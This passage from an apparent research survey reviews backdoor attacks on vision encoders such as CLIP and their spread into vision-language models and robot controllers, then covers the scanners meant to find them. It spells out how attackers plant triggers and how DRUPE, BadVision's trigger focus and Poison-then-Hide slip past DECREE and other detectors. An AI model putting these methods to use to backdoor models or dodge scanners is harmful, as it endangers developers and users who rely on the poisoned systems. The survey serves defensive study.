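| Zero-shot | SVHN | Zero | 53.55% | 100.00% | 11.73% | 11.16% |

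The trained classifiers behaved much like those built on Google's encoder. The zero-shot results need more careful interpretation, and the 100% attack success rate on house numbers (SVHN) is the least informative of the six. With a clean encoder, the SVHN classifier was right on 11.73% of ordinary images, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and it already answered "zero" for more than half of the triggered ones. The attack changed the answer to "zero" for the remaining 46.45%, so the backdoor worked in a narrow sense, but an attacker gains little by controlling a classifier that nobody would use.

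The zero-shot classifier also did poorly on traffic signs, misclassifying about seven in ten. But here the clean classifier labeled only 1.96% of triggered images "stop sign", so the rise to 99.82% after the attack is good evidence that the trigger controls the label. The attack also succeeded on STL10, the only one of the three tasks for which a user might plausibly rely on zero-shot classification.

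The attack also lowered zero-shot accuracy on STL10 by 1.8 points, raising the error rate by a third, from 5.4% to 7.2%. The user doesn't train a zero-shot classifier, so this drop must come from the altered encoder. The loss term L2, which keeps the embeddings of clean images close to their original values, limits this kind of damage but doesn't fully prevent it. A user would probably have to compare the copy with the original CLIP to notice the drop.

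### How a vision-language model inherits the backdoor

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder processes the picture, a small network called the projector converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Developers often take the encoder from somebody else and freeze it, because further training might make it worse. LLaVA-1.5 does this with a CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4 with one called EVA.

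Freezing a backdoored encoder leaves the backdoor intact. Even if the language model has not been tampered with, it cannot detect that the encoder's output is wrong, because it receives the picture only through the encoder. An attacker can publish the altered encoder by itself, or put it into a finished vision-language model and republish the whole model. A projector trained with the original encoder should still work, because the altered encoder produces almost the same output for clean pictures.

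Controlling a vision-language model is harder than controlling a classifier. A CLIP classifier uses a single embedding of perhaps 512 numbers, while LLaVA-1.5 receives a separate list of numbers for each of 576 patches of the picture. An attacker can fool a classifier if the triggered image's embedding falls anywhere in the "truck" region, but has to reproduce far more detail to make a vision-language model describe a particular truck on a particular street.

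*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tested whether two data-poisoning attacks on CLIP could make the encoder represent triggered pictures like a chosen target picture. The attacks raised the average similarity between the triggered pictures and the target by about 0.03 at most, far too little to achieve this. The paper's own attack, BadVision, alters the encoder's weights directly.

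### BadVision

In BadVision, the attacker picks a target picture, such as the Mona Lisa or a cat on a rug, and alters the encoder so that any picture with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as the target. The language model then fluently describes the target at whatever length the user asks for. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 captioned a bus at a bus stop as "a painting of a woman with a beautiful smile". The attacker doesn't need to know which language model the user will choose or what questions people will ask it.

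Like TransTroj, the attack optimises a faint trigger on the clean encoder before it changes any weights. The trigger covers the whole picture and changes each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker then trains the encoder on 5,000 unlabelled photographs. In the notation used for BadEncoder, with t as the target picture, the main loss term is

−(average over x of s(f′(x ⊕ e), f(t)))

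BadVision does not need BadEncoder's L1, because it compares triggered images with the clean encoder's embedding of the target, which is fixed. It keeps a term like L2 for clean images and adds one to hide the backdoor from scanners.

Liu and Zhang tested the attack on LLaVA-1.5 with its CLIP encoder and on MiniGPT-4 with EVA. They counted a success when the caption of a triggered picture mentioned the main subject of the target, such as a cat, even if the rest of the scene didn't match. Few of these successes are likely to be accidental. On pictures from five datasets, the attack success rate was 100% for LLaVA-1.5 and between 98% and 99% for MiniGPT-4. In a separate test on 2,000 pictures without the trigger, the false activation rate was 0%.

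Unlike the TransTroj experiments, the BadVision experiments also tested an optimised pattern of the same strength on the clean encoders. Its average success rate was 25% with LLaVA-1.5 and 2% with MiniGPT-4. An attacker who hadn't supplied the encoder could therefore fool LLaVA-1.5 some of the time, but most of BadVision's success comes from the altered weights.

The backdoor that worked in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 also worked in the 13-billion-parameter version without further training by the attacker. After the encoder was retrained with three passes through 30,000 clean photographs, the attack's average success rate was still 94.17%, so a developer who retrains the encoder instead of freezing it is not necessarily safe.

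### What the eight benchmarks measure

Liu and Zhang used eight benchmarks to measure how much of the models' ability to understand pictures remained. Three score captions by their similarity to human-written ones, two score answers to questions about pictures, and three are versions of POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is present. Each cell below gives the scores for the original encoder, the altered encoder on clean pictures, and the altered encoder on triggered pictures, in that order.

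| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 91.2 / 86.6 / 1.6 | 74.0 / 70.0 / 5.2 |
| Flickr30k (captions) | 71.8 / 67.1 / 0.6 | 58.7 / 55.3 / 4.4 |
| VizWiz (captions) | 83.2 / 79.3 / 1.8 | 57.1 / 50.2 / 6.0 |
| VQAv2 (questions) | 78.5 / 78.4 / 35.1 | 26.8 / 29.0 / 25.6 |
| GQA (questions) | 62.3 / 61.7 / 34.4 | 31.7 / 37.2 / 27.0 |
| POPE, adversarial | 83.7 / 83.6 / 1.2 | 73.3 / 72.1 / 59.6 |
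| POPE, popular | 85.5 / 85.4 / 1.2 | 76.0 / 74.8 / 59.6 |
| POPE, random | 86.9 / 86.8 / 1.2 | 83.0 / 82.9 / 61.6 |

Liu and Zhang summarise the damage to LLaVA-1.5 as an average relative error of 77.6%. Averaging the eight relative falls in the table's scores gives about 86%, so they apparently calculated their figure in some other way. The same calculation gives about 45% for MiniGPT-4. Its caption scores collapsed just as LLaVA's did, but its question-answering scores were already so low that they had little room to fall.

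An average of such different scores is a rough guide at best. POPE's F1 score gives no credit for correctly saying that an object is absent, so a model that answers "no" to everything scores zero even when many of those answers are right. LLaVA's 1.2 therefore probably overstates how wrong it was. The VQAv2 and GQA scores understate its errors, because more than a third of the questions have only two possible answers. With the trigger present, LLaVA answered 54% of these correctly, close to the rate expected from guessing, and 14.73% of the open-ended questions.

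A second version of the attack has no target picture. It pushes the embedding of each triggered picture away from its original position and spreads these embeddings apart. On the five captioning and question-answering benchmarks, this caused an average error of 98.7% in LLaVA-1.5, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.5% to 0.5%. The attack took two hours to prepare, compared with eight for the targeted version. But its results are easier to notice, because some answers were fragments such as "The word" or strings of repeated letters. The targeted version produces a sensible description of the wrong scene, which a person who can't see the picture has no reason to doubt.

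The faint trigger may also be fragile in practice. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that changes to images as they spread online can destroy it, and they leave a more robust invisible trigger as an open problem.

### BadEncoder inside LLaVA

When Liu and Zhang applied BadEncoder to LLaVA's encoder in the same experiments, its success rate averaged only 2.2%, although it had been close to 100% in Jia and colleagues' tests on CLIP. The attack also ruined LLaVA for ordinary use, lowering its COCO caption score on clean pictures from 91.2 to 3.5. On MiniGPT-4's encoder, however, BadEncoder had a success rate of at least 99% on every dataset.

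Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP, which is smaller than EVA, lacked the capacity to learn the backdoor while still working normally. The attack's settings may have contributed just as much. After the attack, the embeddings of clean images had an average similarity of only about 0.55 to the originals, so the encoder was badly damaged even for images without a trigger. Jia and colleagues had to use a very small learning rate on CLIP, which suggests that it is easy to damage. An attacker would discard such a damaged encoder and try again with settings that alter it less. The failure shows that a high score with classifiers doesn't guarantee that BadEncoder will work in LLaVA, but it doesn't establish that the attack cannot work there.

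### One backdoored CLIP in several uses

*Beyond Native Success* (Xiang, Yang and Jiang, 2026) studied this problem systematically with an audit called DIFE. The audit takes a finished set of backdoored weights and varies only how a user employs them, whereas researchers usually test an attack on the task they designed it for. Some uses rely on the image embedding alone, some on the text embedding alone, and others on a comparison of the two.

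Before measuring anything, Xiang and colleagues specify how the trigger can enter each use and what would count as success. If the trigger cannot enter or success is impossible, they mark the combination as not applicable instead of recording a zero. For example, a white square cannot appear in a typed query, so a test that puts the trigger in the query cannot show whether a white-square backdoor is dangerous.

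They reproduced five attacks on a small version of CLIP and tested them mainly on CIFAR10:

| Attack | Zero-shot classification | Classifier trained on frozen embeddings | Image-text retrieval | Re-ranking by a text query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.98% | 99.96% | 0.01% | Not applicable |
| BadCLIP (poisoned image-text pairs) | 99.94% | 99.92% | 0.01% | Not applicable |
| Carlini and Terzis's poisoning | 100% | 100% | 0.01% | Not applicable |
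| ToxicTextCLIP (poisoned captions) | 9.71% | Not applicable | 0.09% | −2.5 points |
| BadCLIP (trained prompts) | 9.73% | 100% | 0.10% | Not applicable |

The first three backdoors remained fully effective in both kinds of classification and had almost no effect on retrieval. Xiang and colleagues then combined clean and backdoored CLIP encoders to find out which encoder was responsible. With the backdoored image encoder and a clean text encoder, the success rate stayed above 99.9%, while the reverse combination gave about 10%, the rate expected from guessing. This was expected for BadEncoder, which alters only the image encoder. The result is more informative for the two poisoning attacks, which train on image-text pairs, because it shows that someone who takes only the image encoder from a poisoned CLIP still gets the whole backdoor.

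Two of the attacks depend on more than the image encoder. ToxicTextCLIP had little effect in any of these uses, but it was also weak in its own test, where the target appeared among the top five results 7.5% of the time. Xiang and colleagues raised this to 21.5% with stronger settings, but the trigger still did not promote the target in other searches. The version of BadCLIP that trains prompts needs both its special prompt and its trigger, and removing either reduced the success rate to about 10%. It reached 100% with a trained classifier, but the attack was made for that kind of test, so the result is weak evidence that the backdoor carries over to a new use.

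The retrieval results may make CLIP search look safer than it is. Zero-shot classification and retrieval both compare image and text embeddings. If BadEncoder gives a triggered picture the embedding of an aeroplane, and an attacker uploads that picture to a searchable collection, a search for "aeroplane" should rank it about as high as a real aeroplane photograph. The 0.01% figure therefore applies to the audit's retrieval task, not to every search engine built on CLIP. In a further test on COCO photographs, the audit also scores image-trigger attacks as zero on queries with a text trigger, although its own rules suggest these cases should count as not applicable.

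A supplier can also attack text-driven uses of CLIP through its text encoder. Xiang and colleagues left the image encoder clean and altered the text encoder so that adding the meaningless word "xbtd" to a query for cars made it behave like a query for aeroplanes. The attack increased the share of COCO searches that ranked the attacker's target first by 52.5 percentage points.

They conclude that an attack's success in its own test does not measure the risk of a set of weights, and the evidence supports this. A backdoor with a perfect score may do nothing in a particular product, and one that seems harmless in one use may work perfectly in another. To know the risk, a user has to test the encoder in the way they intend to use it, usually without knowing the trigger.

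The audit also adds evidence that BadEncoder works on CLIP. In three runs with different random seeds, the attack's zero-shot success rate averaged 99.97% with a standard deviation of 0.02 points, which resolves the earlier concern about single runs, at least for this task. But the audit covers only one size of CLIP and does not test any vision-language model.

### Current vision-language models

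LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 date from 2023, and much stronger models have replaced them. Researchers test backdoors on newer models too, but they don't plant the backdoor in the image encoder alone. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) lists ten representative attacks on vision-language models, and BadVision is the only one that changes the image encoder alone. *BackdoorVLM* itself tests LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL by poisoning their fine-tuning data.

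Two studies from late 2026 that include Qwen3-VL, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* and *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, train only the parts that connect its encoder to its language model. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* does consider a malicious supplier of Qwen3-VL, but its attack adds code to the model and responds to a word in the prompt.

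Nobody appears to have published a test of a malicious image encoder inside Qwen3-VL or a comparable current model. BadVision succeeded with two quite different encoders, so some newer ones are probably vulnerable too. The attack's effectiveness against them is unknown, especially where developers continue to train the encoder along with the rest of the model.

### Robot controllers

Vision-language-action models, which control robots, extend the same design by producing movements instead of text. Zeng and She (2026) note in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* that developers generally inherit the encoders for these models without testing alternatives, and that π0.5, for example, uses a SigLIP encoder that came with an earlier vision-language model.

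*BadVLA* (2025) comes closest to an encoder attack on robot controllers. Its attacker alters the perception module of a finished controller so that camera images containing the trigger get unusual embeddings, then freezes that module and trains the rest on clean data. With OpenVLA in simulation, the robot completed 93% to 100% of its tasks without the trigger and at most 5% with it. The second stage resembles what an honest developer would do with a frozen malicious encoder. But the attacker carries out both stages and starts from a finished controller, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer built a new controller on a malicious encoder.

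Retraining weakens this attack. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, fine-tuned the backdoored OpenVLA on clean data and measured an average ASR of 31.7% for BadVLA. They use ASR differently, to measure how much the trigger reduces the robot's success at its task, with a deduction if the robot also performs worse without the trigger. The robot does not have to make any particular wrong movement.

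Zhou and colleagues' own attack reached 95.3% in the same test, and 79.8% on a real robot arm. Before choosing where to put the backdoor, they measured which parts of a controller change least when users fine-tune it. The image encoder, the projector and the language model all changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that outputs movements. This suggests that a backdoor in the encoder might survive a user's training. However, they altered all three parts together, so they did not test whether altering the encoder alone would be enough.

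*AttackVLA* (2025) classifies all the backdoor attacks on robot controllers published by then as data poisoning, even BadVLA, which also changes the training loss. As with current vision-language models, there seems to be no published test in which the attacker supplies only the image encoder and someone else builds the robot controller.

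## Scanning an encoder before use

A user who downloads an encoder has its weights and can collect ordinary pictures, but does not know the trigger, the target class or whether there is a backdoor. A scanner is a program that examines the model and estimates whether it has a backdoor. It must measure some property that differs between backdoored and clean models. An attacker who knows which property the scanner measures can train the encoder to score as normal, and several attacks do this.

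### Scanners built for classifiers

Neural Cleanse, one of the best-known scanners, relies on trigger inversion, which means searching for a small pattern that makes a model behave as if backdoored. It takes each class in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that answer for pictures of everything else. In a clean classifier, the patches for different classes should have broadly similar sizes. If a backdoor already links a small trigger to one class, the patch for that class should be much smaller than the rest. Neural Cleanse measures the difference with an anomaly index:

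index = |patch size − median patch size| / (1.4826 · MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of the patch sizes from their median. A patch smaller than the median with an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. If the median patch covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 20, a patch of 60 pixels has an index of 1.35, which is below the threshold, and a patch of 30 pixels has an index of 2.36, which is above it.

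Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers built on BadEncoder's encoders. The anomaly indices ranged from 1.25 to 1.94, so Neural Cleanse missed every backdoor. They also tried MNTD, which trains on many clean and backdoored models to learn to tell them apart, but it did no better than chance.

Neural Cleanse can sometimes find this kind of backdoor, but only in certain classifiers. In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues put a backdoor in an encoder, using a picture of the house number "one" as the reference image, and trained three classifiers on the encoder. They scanned each classifier with Neural Cleanse and ABS, another scanner for classifiers.

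| Classifier's task | Includes the target class | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| STL10 (objects) | No | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | No | 1.49 | 0.36 |

Both scanners flagged only the house-number classifier. Neural Cleanse's score of 2.18 is just above the threshold and Jia and colleagues' highest score is just below it, so small differences in training may determine whether Neural Cleanse detects BadEncoder even on the attacker's task. On the other two tasks, it would have passed an encoder that was dangerous for anyone using it to read house numbers. To scan an encoder this way, a user would have to guess the attacker's task, collect labelled pictures for it and train a classifier, which took about an hour for house numbers.

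MNTD has a different problem, which is the amount of computation it requires. Feng and colleagues note that it needs 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models to train on, and that making one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning can take 48 hours. At that rate, one machine would need about 11 years to make the backdoored models alone. BadEncoder alters a finished encoder and takes less time, but making the clean models would still require a great deal of computation.

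### How DECREE searches without labels

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to scan the encoder directly, without labels, a classifier or any knowledge of the target. It has no classes to go through one by one, so it looks instead for a spot in the embedding space where a small pattern can send every picture at once. BadEncoder creates such a spot at the reference image's embedding. The effect is very large. This table gives the average cosine similarity between pairs of pictures, measured on 1,024 random CIFAR10 images:

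| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The following year, *Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues) reported nearly the same contrast for BadEncoder, with 0.99 for triggered pictures and 0.27 for clean ones.

A user cannot make this comparison directly without the trigger, so DECREE searches for a substitute:

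1. It starts with a random pattern t and a random mask a. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0, which leaves the pixel alone, and 1, which replaces it with the pattern.
2. It applies the same pattern and mask to a batch of ordinary, unlabelled pictures. Each picture x becomes (1 − a)·x + a·t.
3. The encoder turns these pictures into embeddings, and DECREE computes the average cosine similarity over all pairs.
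4. DECREE adjusts t and a by gradient descent to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times.
5. It divides the size of the final mask by the largest size possible. If the result is below 0.1, it flags the encoder.

A large enough pattern always exists, even for a clean encoder, because a pattern that covers the whole picture makes all pictures identical. An encoder for which a very small pattern is enough shows evidence of a backdoor. In an example from Tao and colleagues, the pattern's size was 13.55 for a backdoored encoder and 168.82 for a clean one. If these sizes count pixels in a 32-by-32 picture, the patterns cover about 1.3% and 16.5% of it, which are below and above DECREE's 10% threshold.

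The pattern DECREE found was much smaller than the attacker's trigger, which in such experiments is a square of 100 pixels, and it appeared in a different place. DECREE doesn't have to recover the real trigger, since any small pattern that makes the encoder produce nearly the same output for all pictures reveals the backdoor.

### DECREE's results and their limits

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders, including some trained on ImageNet and some versions of CLIP. It flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of the 111 clean ones. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds. DECREE also worked on encoders trained on CIFAR10 when the scan used images from STL10, so the user does not need the supplier's pretraining images. Its search follows gradients through the encoder, which requires access to the weights, so customers of a service that returns only embeddings cannot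 run it.

The three backdoored encoders it missed were all versions of CLIP whose attacker used captions instead of a picture as the target. Several captions described the same target, which probably spread out the triggered embeddings.

These results come from favourable conditions. For attacks with a target picture, Feng and colleagues included only encoders with an attack success rate of at least 99%, which excluded weaker backdoors that might be harder to find. They also report that DECREE can fail on triggers that cover the whole picture. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because two alarms in 111 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. Both alarms came from the same group of 30 small encoders.

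They also tried to defeat their own scanner by adding a term to the attack's loss that penalized similar embeddings among triggered pictures. The encoder's score rose to 0.14, which was enough to escape detection, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. They concluded that an attacker would find it difficult to both avoid detection and keep a high success rate.

Some simple geometry supports this for an attack with a single reference image. Scale all embeddings to length 1, let m be the mean embedding of the triggered pictures, and let r be the reference image's embedding. The average similarity between triggered pictures and the reference is m·r. The average similarity over all pairs of triggered pictures, counting each picture's pair with itself, is m·m, and

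m·m ≥ (m·r)²

If the triggered pictures have an average similarity of 0.99 to the reference, their average similarity to one another is at least 0.98. An attack that brings every triggered picture close to one point also brings the pictures close to each other. But an attack can fool a classifier without doing this, because a triggered picture only has to land somewhere in the target class's region.

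### Three attacks that escaped DECREE

Later attacks succeeded where this first attempt had failed. The table gives DECREE's results on three of them, with BadEncoder for comparison:

| Attack | Models scanned | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 10 | 10 |
| DRUPE | 10 | 0 |
| BadVision | 2 | 0 |
| Poison-then-Hide | 10 | 0 |

DRUPE, the attack by Tao and colleagues, spreads the triggered embeddings over the region of the target class. It makes altered copies of several reference images, pulls each triggered image towards the nearest copy and pushes the triggered images away from one another. Another part of the loss reduces the distance between the triggered embeddings as a group and the clean ones, so that the triggered ones no longer form a separate cluster.

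The similarity between triggered pictures averaged 0.39 with DRUPE across nine combinations of encoder and task, compared with 0.96 with BadEncoder and 0.31 for clean pictures. By the inequality above, their average similarity to any single embedding can be no more than about 0.62, so DECREE has no tight cluster to find. DRUPE's attack success rate was still 97.65%, compared with 99.01% for BadEncoder. Evading DECREE therefore lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points, rather than the 30 points that Feng and colleagues had found. DRUPE also evaded Beatrix, which checks individual pictures while the system is in use.

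Ten encoders are a small sample, and a scanner that caught a quarter of DRUPE's encoders could miss ten in a row by chance. All ten also had the same pretraining data and target class.

DRUPE leaves some smaller clusters, because pictures that go to the same reference image remain fairly close together. When Tao and colleagues took 80% of the pictures for a scan from one such cluster, DECREE caught nine of ten encoders. It caught two at 60% and none at 40%. A real defender does not know which pictures belong together, and sorting them by their clean embeddings did not help. With three reference images, the chance that 15 randomly chosen pictures all fall in one cluster is about (1/3)¹⁴, or 1 in 5 million.

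This estimate is probably too discouraging, because the test needed only about 80% of the pictures to match. The chance that at least 12 of 15 pictures fall in one cluster is about 1 in 1,200, and at DECREE's speed a defender could scan 1,200 random selections in several hours. But a pattern that has to work on only 15 pictures is easier to find in a clean encoder than one that has to work on more, so this strategy could produce many false alarms. It would need its own test on clean encoders before anyone could rely on it.

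BadVision could not use DRUPE's solution because it needs all triggered images to have nearly the same embedding as one target image. Liu and Zhang therefore keep this cluster of embeddings but make it harder to find. While training the encoder, they run a search similar to DECREE's for a faint pattern that makes all embeddings alike but differs from the real trigger. They then train the encoder to respond to that pattern as a clean encoder would. They call the method trigger focus because only the real trigger ends up activating the backdoor.

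DECREE scored BadVision's versions of CLIP and EVA at 0.220 and 0.498, close to its scores for clean encoders and well above the 0.1 threshold. It correctly flagged both encoders when Liu and Zhang altered them with BadEncoder instead. They also plotted the embeddings of 1,000 photographs with the pattern that DECREE found. The pattern drew the embeddings together when BadVision was used without trigger focus, but had little effect when trigger focus was included. The evidence is limited to one encoder of each type, but it supports their explanation. It also suggests that a better search might detect BadVision, since the property that DECREE looks for is still there.

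Poison-then-Hide seems to evade DECREE for yet another reason. Jin and colleagues scanned five ResNet50 models as the attacker would release them and five after the user had fine-tuned them, and DECREE flagged none of the ten. Its failure on the released models is unsurprising because the backdoor is still dormant, but in the fine-tuned models the trigger worked on most pictures. The attack has no loss term that makes triggered embeddings nearly identical, so the property DECREE measures may never have developed.

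Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five fine-tuned models, but the real target class was not among the five it ranked as most suspicious, so it probably flagged the model by chance rather than by detecting the backdoor. Neither scanner flagged any of the ten clean models. Jin and colleagues did not include a BadEncoder model in this comparison. Including one would have confirmed that their version of DECREE worked.

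### Looking past a class's ordinary features

DRUPE hides the backdoor from scanners that examine embeddings, but the attack works only if the user's classifier gives triggered pictures the target label. A scanner that examines the classifier may therefore still detect the backdoor.

MMBD, a scanner for classifiers, searches for an artificial input for each class that maximises the class's margin, meaning its score minus the highest score of any other class. A backdoored model often learns its trigger so strongly that the target class can reach an unusually large margin. But a class with distinctive features, such as a particular traffic sign, can also reach a large margin without a backdoor.

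*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) makes the search for a backdoor avoid the ordinary features of the class being tested, because those features can make a clean class look more suspicious than a backdoored one. Suppose a class's score depends on two weights, one for its ordinary features and one for everything else. A clean class has weights (3, 0) and the backdoored class has weights (2, 1). If the input can be any vector of length 1, the highest possible scores are 3 for the clean class and about 2.24 for the backdoored one, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the input must also be at right angles to the ordinary features, the highest scores are 0 and 1, so the backdoored class looks more suspicious.

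In a real network, the two kinds of feature partly overlap. The method uses about ten clean pictures of each class to estimate which internal features the class normally relies on. It then penalises, but does not forbid, search results that resemble those features.

Yang and colleagues tested this on DRUPE by scanning five traffic-sign classifiers five times each. Their addition raised MMBD's detection rate from 4% to 60%, counting only detections that also identified the correct target class. The improvement is large, but repeated scans of the same five classifiers provide much less evidence than scans of 25 different ones. In the main experiments, the scanner also produced false positives in 14% of scans of clean traffic-sign classifiers, compared with 4% for CIFAR10 classifiers.

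Like Neural Cleanse, the method needs a classifier, labelled pictures and a task that includes the attacker's target class. It does not scan the encoder itself, so it is most useful to someone who has already built a system on the encoder and wants to check it before putting it into service.

### Scanners for CLIP

A supplier can also hide a backdoor in CLIP's text encoder. *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AMDET, which scans the text encoder for words or phrases that act as triggers. AMDET would not find BadEncoder's backdoor, which is in the image encoder.

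AMDET detects backdoors by their effect on how a text encoder represents the words in a sentence. The encoder produces a list of numbers for each word, and in an ordinary sentence these lists differ. When a sentence contains the trigger, a backdoored encoder produces very similar lists, apparently because the network's attention concentrates on the trigger. AMDET searches for an artificial word that has this effect and also moves the sentence far from its original meaning. It needs a trusted clean model for comparison, such as the official CLIP, and in one experiment it detected no backdoors without one. This is a serious limitation if the original trainer is the attacker, since there may be no clean version.

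The search also succeeded on OpenAI's own text encoder, which Wang and colleagues treat as clean. They call the result a natural backdoor feature, a weakness that resembles a backdoor but that nobody planted. To filter out such cases, AMDET makes small changes to the artificial word and measures how the search's loss changes. The loss tends to form a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural weakness.

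On 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET caught 88.89% of the backdoors, and 91.87% of its alarms were correct. With CLIP encoders, it caught about 91% of backdoors, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 13% of clean models. With SigLIP encoders, it raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoors. Natural weaknesses in CLIP may explain the difference, though the researchers do not test this.

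A third kind of CLIP backdoor leaves both encoders unchanged. Some companies adapt CLIP for customers by training a small extra network that adjusts the text prompts to suit each picture, and a dishonest company can put the backdoor in that network. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for this case. The scanner needs the model's weights, about 1,000 unrelated, unlabeled pictures and a list of classes that the attacker might have targeted.

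For each class on the list, CLIP-Inspector searches for a faint pattern that covers the whole image and makes the model choose that class for many different images. It then checks whether one class's pattern was unusually easy to find and whether that pattern works unusually well on other images. Jindal and colleagues argue that older scanners fail here because they look for small patches. Their searches tend to change a few pixels drastically, while many newer triggers change every pixel slightly.

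CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly. It gave a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one 97.3% of the time, compared with 49.5% for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing. Most of the 50 models had backdoors, so the test measures the scanner's detection rate more reliably than its false alarm rate.

Its default rule flags a model if the highest class score is at least two standard deviations above the average. If the scores for 50 classes followed a bell curve, at least one would be that high about two-thirds of the time in a clean model. The scores may well follow another distribution, but a threshold based on known clean models would still be safer. Jindal and colleagues recommend using one when such models are available.

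CLIP-Inspector reportedly also works on backdoors in the encoder itself. Jin and colleagues adapted it to Poison-then-Hide, and it flagged all five of their CLIP models. They do not say how many clean models the adapted version would flag, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears. But retraining the models with the patterns it had found reduced the real trigger's success rate to 2.15%, about the rate expected from guessing among 45 classes, so the patterns must have had much in common with the real trigger. The five models had apparently already been fine-tuned, so the result does not show that the scanner would find the dormant backdoor in a newly downloaded encoder. The scanner also works only on CLIP and similar models, because it needs text to define the classes.

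### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms if malicious encoders are rare. If a hub holds 10,000 encoders, ten of them backdoored, a scanner that catches 95% of backdoored encoders and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones would flag about 200 clean encoders and nine or ten backdoored ones. The example is hypothetical, but its 2% false-alarm rate is close to DECREE's in its original test.

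| | Encoders | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 10 | 9.5 |
| Clean | 9,990 | 199.8 |

The scanner finds nine or ten of the malicious encoders and raises about 200 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 20 is correct. A false-alarm rate of 13%, like AMDET's on CLIP, would produce about 1,300 false alarms.

A second scanner with the same error rates would reduce the 200 false alarms to about four and still confirm nine of the malicious encoders, if the two scanners' errors were independent. They might not be, because a natural weakness that resembles a backdoor could trigger a false alarm in both. The hub would need other evidence before accusing a supplier.

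False alarms matter less to a single user, who can choose a different encoder. A user has more reason to worry about the encoders that pass. With the assumed figures, a pass lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But if all ten attackers had used a method that the scanner cannot detect, just as DECREE could not detect DRUPE, the chance after a pass would still be about 1 in 1,000.

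## Spotting triggered images during use

A user who cannot tell whether an encoder has a backdoor can still use it and check every incoming image instead. To exploit a backdoor, the attacker has to submit an image with the trigger, and the encoder has to give that image a false embedding. *DeDe* (2024) describes a filter that looks for these false embeddings, so it assumes nothing about what the trigger looks like or how the attacker planted the backdoor. Other filters also look for false embeddings and differ mainly in what they compare each embedding with.

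### Triggers that people cannot see

The simplest way to spot a triggered image is to have a person look at it. Anyone would notice BadEncoder's white square, but nobody inspects every frame from a car's camera. Where people do review images, as in hospitals or content moderation, the attacker needs a trigger that they will miss.

In the INACTIVE attack, Zhang and colleagues train a small network to add a barely visible trigger to images. One loss term keeps the trigger's colours distinct from the alterations used in pretraining. Without that term, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR10 fell from 99.58% to 67.84%.

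Structural similarity measures how visible a trigger is by comparing the local brightness, contrast and pattern of the original and triggered images. It equals 1 when they are identical. In a test on CLIP, INACTIVE's triggered images had a similarity of 0.98 to the originals, against 0.28 for BadEncoder's. The attack success rates were about the same, at 99.95% and 99.99%.

BadEncoder's similarity of 0.28 looks too low, because its usual square covers only 5% of a large picture and leaves the rest untouched. Zhang and colleagues also report a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.98 decibels for BadEncoder here, which corresponds to an average squared error of about 10% of the largest possible value. The usual square could cause at most 5%, so they must have used a larger one or compared the pictures in some other way. On small pictures, where the square covers about 10%, similarity averaged 0.84 for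 BadEncoder and 0.98 for INACTIVE, which is probably a fairer comparison.

Structural similarity also poorly predicts what people notice, since a white square is obvious even when it changes few pixels. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked people to inspect images. INACTIVE fooled them 49.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the visible patch from Saha and colleagues' poisoning attack. The INACTIVE result is about what you would expect from guessing if half the images had triggers. INACTIVE still leaves slight colour changes that a careful viewer may detect.

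DSBA, by Wang and colleagues, optimises a separate trigger for each image. A generator network makes a faint change to the image, usually of at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker alternates between training the generator and the encoder, so each adapts to the other. Across nine combinations of pretraining data and task, the attack success rate ranged from 93.14% to 99.67%, averaging 96.02%, and the structural similarity between clean and triggered images was 0.99. The attack took about ten hours on one GPU, twice as long as BadEncoder.

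Wang and colleagues also tested IMPERATIVE, apparently an earlier version of INACTIVE, and measured an attack success rate of 71.43% to 87.16%, well below the 99.09% average published for INACTIVE. The versions may differ, and researchers presenting a new attack have little reason to tune an old one. Still, the gap suggests that invisible triggers are harder to get working than the original results imply.

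### Embeddings that stand out

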